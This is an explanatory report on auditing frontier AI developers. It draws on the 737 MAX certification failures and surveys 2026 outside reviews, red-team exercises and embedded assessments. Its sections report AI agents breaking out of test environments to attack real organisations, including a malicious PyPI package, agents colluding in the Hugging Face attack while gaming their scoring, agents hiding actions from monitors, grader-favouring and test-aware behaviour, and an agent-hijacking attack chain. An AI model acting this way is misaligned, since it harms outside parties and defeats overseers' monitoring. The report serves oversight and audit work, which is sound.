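Aviation has well-established rules for auditing how parts fit together, but they failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that false readings from a single sensor had caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose of the aircraft down.

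*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked to review how it had certified the system. The MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. For such aircraft, the manufacturer has to show that the changed parts, and any parts the changes affect, comply with the rules, but nobody has to reassess the rest.

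The panel found that the FAA and Boeing had followed this process and that it worked for separate changes. But the process did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes, how systems worked together, or how pilots would respond. It also did not require anyone to analyse all the interactions across the whole aircraft. Auditors of AI developers who re-examine only what a change affects could make the same mistake, since they can trace only the effects that somebody has noticed.

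MCAS changed during development. Its designers first intended it for a manoeuvre at high speed, then modified it for low speeds at which the nose might pitch up. The panel said this turned a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one. Boeing's extensive, fragmented certification documents did not present the system "as a complete and integrated function", according to the passage quoted in Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess properly how Boeing proposed to certify it. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, suggested that poor communication might explain why nobody had dealt with the consequences of the change.

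MCAS may not have been sound even on its own, since an auditor examining it alone might have objected to its reliance on one sensor. The panel also found that the FAA had applied some available rules on integration and human factors only partly or not at all. Brundage and colleagues blame excessive self-certification and commercial pressure. The certification therefore suffered from both weak examination of a component and the lack of an overall view, and each made the other harder to notice.

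Members of the panel recommended assessing every change from the top down, as part of a whole that includes the pilots and maintenance crews. The depth of the assessment would depend on the change's effect. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how the FAA appointed an independent team of safety, system and flight-test experts to evaluate Boeing's redesign of MCAS. At an AI developer, the equivalent of the pilots would be the staff who receive the alerts and have to decide within minutes whether to stop a model.

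### What research on integration audits covers

The 737 MAX is also the opening example in a review of research on AI audits. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for "system integration audits", which examine how components, systems and people work together. They gathered 4,259 documents, mostly through database searches in November 2024, and found only 58 that treated integration as a central part of an AI audit. They distinguish three places where an auditor can look:

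- Inter-component integration is between the parts of one AI system. An auditor might check whether patient records reach a diagnostic model without formatting errors.
- System-environment integration is between an AI system and the people or workplace around it, such as doctors who use the model's advice to decide which patients to see first.
- Multi-system integration is between two or more AI systems. For example, a language model's summaries of patient records might feed a separate model that predicts a patient's risk.

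About two thirds of the 58 documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. The documents assessed 33 qualities, most often general ones such as technical performance and transparency. Only three were specific to integration. Compatibility, or whether the connections between parts work, appeared in 10.3 per cent of the documents. Completeness, or whether a process has all the parts it needs, appeared in 8.6 per cent, and oversight, or whether someone has clear authority over each connection, in 6.9 per cent. Some documents presented a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system, which is itself an abstraction error.

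Most of the audits had no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Only about a quarter of the documents described audits that directly involved outside suppliers, though suppliers often control one side of the connection. Access was a common obstacle. In an ethics audit of AstraZeneca's AI development, for example, the company's dependence on partners for data and models limited what the auditors could examine.

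Fewer than 30 per cent of the documents covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Auditors of these systems usually assessed the original model and its later use separately, and the model's provider rarely worked with the company using it. There is therefore the least research on how a model and its later use affect each other, the connection that matters most for a model with thousands of business customers.

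The review excluded technical standards and non-English sources, relied mainly on academic databases, and does not cover work published since its searches. Davis and colleagues also did not assess whether the audits achieved their aims, so the review cannot be used to estimate how many faults an integration audit would find that separate component audits would miss.

### Models that broke out of misconfigured tests

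Anthropic's own testing had integration failures in 2026. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious package that Mythos 5 put on PyPI, a public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had run some of the tests with an outside contractor. It later halted external cybersecurity evaluations, and Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

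Separate audits could easily have missed this danger. In the eight-component example, the auditor of capability tests asks whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities, and would count a model breaking into its targets as evidence that they had. An auditor of the deployment safeguards would look at the public product, where these models were not running, and an auditor of weight security would look for people trying to get in. None of the three would necessarily ask whether the test could reach the outside world.

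A contractor adds another interface. Suppose the contractor builds the practice targets and assumes the developer has cut off the internet, while the developer assumes the contractor's software can reach only those targets. The test is contained if either assumption is true, but if both are false, the model can attack an outside party's systems even though each company follows its own procedures. Excluding the contractor from the audit would leave the developer's assumption unchecked. This is only one way such a failure could happen, but an auditor could look for it in an afternoon by asking both companies who is responsible for the network connection.

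### Tracing one decision from end to end

Financial auditors use walkthroughs to follow a transaction. An auditor can also use one to follow a single decision through all the components and find gaps between them. For a model release, the auditor can begin with the minutes of the meeting that approved it and obtain the summary the committee read. From there, the auditor works back to the test transcripts, the checkpoint, the graders and the training data, then forward to the filters in the live service and the first month of alerts. At each handover, the auditor compares what one team delivered with what the next team thought it had received.

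In the earlier example, the testers used only English text, although the product accepts images and dozens of languages. They may well have noted this limitation in their full results. But if the summary for the committee said only that the biology tests were complete, neither the committee nor the safeguards team would have learned of it. One specialist who read the transcripts and another who read the minutes could each conclude that the work was careful. Someone who traced the decision through both records would see where the limitation was left out.

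Each trace covers only one path. If an important warning was lost on the way to one decision in five, five randomly chosen traces would have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one such decision, and ten would have an 89 per cent chance.

### Testing across interfaces

Traces rely on records, which may not show how the components behave together. Davis and colleagues note that in aerospace, auditors must test for a fault at the level where it occurs, so finding system-level faults requires testing the whole system. They list four common integration faults from an aerospace case study. The table applies these faults to the hypothetical AI developer.

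| Fault | How it might occur | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Steps happen in the wrong order | The service switches to a new model an hour before the matching filter starts | Send known attack requests throughout the changeover |
| Safety margins are too small | Staff remove a filter because the new model refuses more requests | Turn off one safeguard at a time in a protected copy and measure what the others stop |
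| Warnings do not reach the right people | An alert about an internal agent goes to a team that cannot stop it | Create a harmless false alarm and record who learns of it, when, and what they can do |
| Unexpected inputs cause unexpected actions | An agent treats a sentence in a customer's document as an instruction | Feed unusual but harmless output from one component into the next |

Testing every combination would often be impossible. A product with six settings of three options each has 3⁶ = 729 configurations. A standard experimental design can cover every pair of options in 18 of them. Testing those 18 would reveal a problem that occurs whenever a certain tool is used with a certain filter setting, as long as the test recognises the problem. It can miss a problem that occurs only when three particular options are combined.

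Before a model starts a cybersecurity test, the auditor can run a harmless program inside the test environment that tries to contact a server the auditor controls. If the program succeeds, the environment is not isolated. If it fails but raises no alert, the developer might not notice a model that keeps trying. When a contractor is involved, the developer and the contractor should both receive the alert, and the auditor should repeat the check whenever either company changes its part of the set-up.

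### Listing what nobody examined

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state what the auditor left out and why, for instance because of limited resources, irrelevance or refusal of access. The researchers who audited the hiring company Pymetrics, one of the cases in the review by Davis and colleagues, restricted their work to a single product and put equal weight on "understanding what we were not auditing". A useful list also shows which claims each gap affects and what the conclusion takes for granted as a result. Part of the list for the hypothetical developer might look like this:

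| Unexamined part | Reason | Claim affected | What the conclusion assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's control of the data centre | The landlord refused access | Nobody can copy the weights undetected | The landlord's own security audit is accurate and current |
| Variant for one large customer | Outside the agreed scope | The model gives no serious help with biological weapons | The variant has the same safeguards as the public product |
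| Handover from graders to safety post-training | Lack of time | The model refuses disguised requests | Training used the scores that the graders actually gave |
| Agents' action logs before March | The developer had deleted them | Nobody obtained such help unnoticed through internal agents | The agents behaved no worse before March than afterwards |

Readers can infer nothing about the developer when a part went unexamined for lack of time, but they might when the developer refused access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without adequate justification, as auditors in other fields do. An independent body would settle disputes over whether the justification was adequate.

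The list should also affect the wording of the main conclusion, because many readers will never reach a table near the end of the report. If the main claim depends on an assumption in the last column being true, the auditor should narrow the claim. For example, an auditor who hasn't examined the customer's variant could conclude that the public product gives no serious help with biological weapons, but could not extend that conclusion to all the developer's models.

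## What partial audits of frontier developers have examined so far

Outsiders have examined parts of several frontier developers since 2025, but few of these examinations were full audits. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1, the lowest of their assurance levels, as the peak of current practice. Developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts, whose terms are rarely public.

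Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes two activities that people often group together as auditing. An outsider doing "fact generation" produces new evidence, for example by attacking a safeguard, while one doing "evidence analysis" judges what the available evidence supports. He doubts that one organisation should do both, because they take different skills. Most engagements so far have involved only one of them.

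### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined redacted and unredacted drafts of that argument. Anthropic chose the claim and supplied the evidence. The reviewers had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and they did not expect their methods to withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

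METR did another such review for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, covering versions of Anthropic's report dated 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the later version generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. METR (2026) also promised to review the report again if changes in the final public text affected its opinions.

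A third review, published in May, covered one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that AI might automate AI research. METR (2026) was more critical in this one. Its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic relied on. It also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The section covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither it nor the review applied to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

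These reviews nearly meet the definition of an audit, because a third party used non-public information to check a developer's claims. But METR mostly checked whether the argument followed from the evidence, without examining the practices that produced it. Misuse by customers and theft of the weights by outsiders were separate questions from sabotage by the model.

### Tests of models before release

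Outsiders have examined models more often than any other part of a developer's work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final release candidates. It named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers.

In June 2026, METR (2026) received API access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a version without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but warned that the figure depended heavily on its own judgments in processing the results. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published.

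Apollo Research tested the same model for deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with earlier models and pre-release checkpoints. Its *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Because this finding is relative, readers also need to know how risky the earlier models were.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI had early access to the system and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent's instructions. The combined attack worked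 about half the time and let the attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

This result supports testing across interfaces. CAISI's team had expertise in both conventional security and agent hijacking. A specialist in only conventional security might have dismissed the two vulnerabilities as harmless, and one in only agent hijacking might never have found them. OpenAI also worked with the UK AI Security Institute to attack its own safeguards against biological misuse.

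All of these audits were evaluations of particular models or products. They did not establish whether the developer had followed its own release procedure or had run other models with weaker safeguards. The testers' own equipment can also be a risk. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that model activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests at two outside partners.

### Internal agents and the systems that monitor them

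In 2026 outsiders began to examine how developers use their own models. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to systems and information, and its staff answered questions throughout. METR (2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had fixed some of the vulnerabilities by the time METR published its account in March.

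METR had reviewed the same sabotage report, so Rein could use his attacks to test assumptions that a document reviewer had to accept. The finding covers only the monitoring and security systems he attacked.

OpenAI allowed a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and supplied devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

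The finding that the monitors had serious gaps was well supported, but the two organisations did not verify OpenAI's statement that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

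METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the widest assessment of internal use so far, examined the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, read their reasoning, and drew on non-public information about how staff used the models. It organised its findings by means (what harm agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's controls would let them).

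METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes as agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This finding does not mean that such a deployment occurred.

This assessment comes closest to an audit across companies, because METR analysed both its own evidence and the developers' evidence. But it covered one kind of risk over one month, and the companies took part voluntarily. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could release. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

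According to Buck Shlegeris, METR deliberately made the companies in its report hard to compare. That probably made it easier for the companies to share embarrassing facts, but it also keeps customers from using the report to choose the developer with better controls.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR and Redwood also investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident largely determined which part they examined. METR published its report on 26 August, and its title limited the scope to the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration".

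METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test scored them. An auditor examining one agent at a time could have missed how the agents worked together.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood did the work on site. OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To read all the messages and files in that time, each researcher would have had to read about eight a minute for eight hours a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having much worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the agents'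 output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The independent investigation gave outsiders a much fuller account of the incident than a test of the public product could have, but it could not show how often OpenAI's agents misbehaved elsewhere. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the allegation is true, the investigation covered only one of many such incidents.

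### Management certificates and secure enclaves

Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, and keep reviewing whether its process works. An outside certification body checks documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that they follow the process. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter audits in between.

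This is an audit of the developer's management system against a written criterion. The company proposes which activities the certificate covers. To confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, an auditor doesn't need to run a capability test or decide how much danger is acceptable. A certificate therefore supports a finding about governance but provides little evidence about whether a particular model gives serious help with biological weapons.

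Accountants are trying to connect the two kinds of evidence. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service that pairs a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the market's growth.

The pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute addressed a different obstacle, the secrecy of both models and tests. It used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer's hardware that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. After each party checks a signed record of the program inside, the developer can send in encrypted weights and the evaluator can send in encrypted questions. Only the agreed results come out. The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train a model on them, and the evaluator never receives the weights.

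The pilot provided evidence about the method, not about the safety of Anthropic's products. Even a mature enclave would help only with work that the parties can specify in advance. If the agreed output is only a score, the auditor can't read the transcripts to find out whether the model recognised the test.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal systems. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

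METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can remove information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over publication, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open.

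Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. First-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is using first-tier access to examine the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

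UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and that it compares the arrangement to the permanent examiners in large banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for a public regulator, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. But METR's remit covers incidents and practices as well as models, so the arrangement could become an audit if METR checks them systematically against Anthropic's commitments.

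### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". That month OpenAI also published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

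| Assessor and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Similar to internal risk teams; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | No veto; METR can challenge redactions publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models, checkpoints, data and periods; approved staff | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them |
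| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, training and test attempts, and monitoring records from that run | Public findings after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests after training | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents | Editorial control, but no results on models used only internally |
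| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Goodfire's work seems closest to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, in which an outsider adds expertise or capacity to the developer's own. It may make models safer, but its main purpose is not to check OpenAI's claims.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce staff were to spend six weeks at OpenAI, from early December 2026 to about mid-January 2027. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full,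 unredacted findings. Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's.

Because of the ban on publishing results for internal-only models, if Transluce found a serious weakness in how OpenAI tests such a model, the committee would learn the details, but outsiders might learn only that restrictions had affected the report. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which would include how test results affect release decisions.

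Apollo's terms restrict interviews more than documents. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can propose names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under a further condition quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

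According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. An outsider would find it hard to tell which reason applied, since a document can contain both a trade secret and evidence of a mistake.

Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems before writing formal reports. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. thezvi welcomed the work but observed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI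 follows its own safety practices and commitments. By that measure, the assessments are valuable evaluations and reviews but not yet a company-wide audit.

### The dismissed researchers

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had been close to its work with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public promise, and said nobody had a good answer.

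The three say OpenAI is retreating from that promise. Korbak called it an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

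Public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed the researchers, but the agreements show that the access announced in November is narrower than an employee's. The case may make other staff cautious, because the alleged rule-breaking concerned information shared during a collaboration with outsiders. An embedded assessor should therefore not treat employees' silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

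### Coverage of the eight components

The table compares these engagements with the components of the example developer. Unpublished work may have covered more, especially in security.

| Component | Examination by outsiders | Public coverage by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Apollo is due to see data relevant to subversion at OpenAI | Very little |
| Pre-training run | No direct examination in these engagements | None found |
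| Reinforcement-learning environments and graders | Redwood reviewed OpenAI's study of accidentally graded reasoning; Apollo and METR are due to examine training | Rare, but growing |
| Safety post-training | Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's training against scheming; Transluce is due to review alignment tests | Rare |
| Capability tests | METR, Apollo and government institutes ran their own; SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's biological and chemical work | Frequent |
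| Deployment safeguards | The UK institute attacked biological safeguards; CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent | Fairly frequent |
| Internal agents | METR assessed four developers; METR and Redwood tested monitors and investigated an attack | Several times in 2026 |
| Weight security | Rein attacked some of Anthropic's security systems | Rare |

Outsiders have mostly examined the later parts of the development pipeline. Even where these examinations are frequent, an evaluator who runs a separate capability test learns about the model but may learn little about whether the developer's own tests were adequate. Replicating some of the developer's tests or reviewing their design would provide that evidence.

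Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI shows why the neglected early parts of development matter. Apollo reports that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. Testers can detect this tendency in a finished model, but they need checkpoints and grader records to determine when it arose in training.

### How access and money affect the choice

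The access that an audit requires explains much of this pattern. A developer can let an outsider test a model through an API without revealing its data or code, but examining a training run exposes much more. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that independent experiments on unreleased models would ideally need access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment and, according to thezvi, also asked to analyse internal incidents at OpenAI, but OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one training run. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but METR's published proposal and OpenAI's announcement support the point that the agreed assessment was narrower than METR had proposed.

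Assessors also have to decide how to rate what they could not see. Buck Shlegeris argues that if they make their best guess, a developer with something embarrassing to hide benefits from hiding it, but if they assume the worst, the developer can dismiss the rating as uninformed. The second problem affected AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers from public information. It gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little, which made the rating less credible to some Google DeepMind staff.

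METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot with OpenAI, which covers the computing and provides devices and workspace. These policies remove one reason to please the developer, but the assessor still needs the developer's permission to continue. Other funders must also pay for staff, so a short engagement is easier to afford than years of work on every component.

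Paid auditing can expand with demand, but the auditors depend on fees from the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other payment models. They also propose accrediting auditors and creating an independent body to oversee them. Desai warns that without such standards, two developers could meet the same commitment under the White House accord with assessments of very different quality.

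Qualified people are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Krywko also reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none, but worries that evaluators who share an office and social life with employees will find it hard to criticise them.

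Working inside a company can also affect an assessor's test results. In August 2026 Transluce found that models behaved somewhat differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to, and tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI-lab employee. The average effects were small, but an embedded assessor who tests a model only through an employee-style account could get better answers than customers do. The assessor can check for this by repeating some tests through ordinary accounts.
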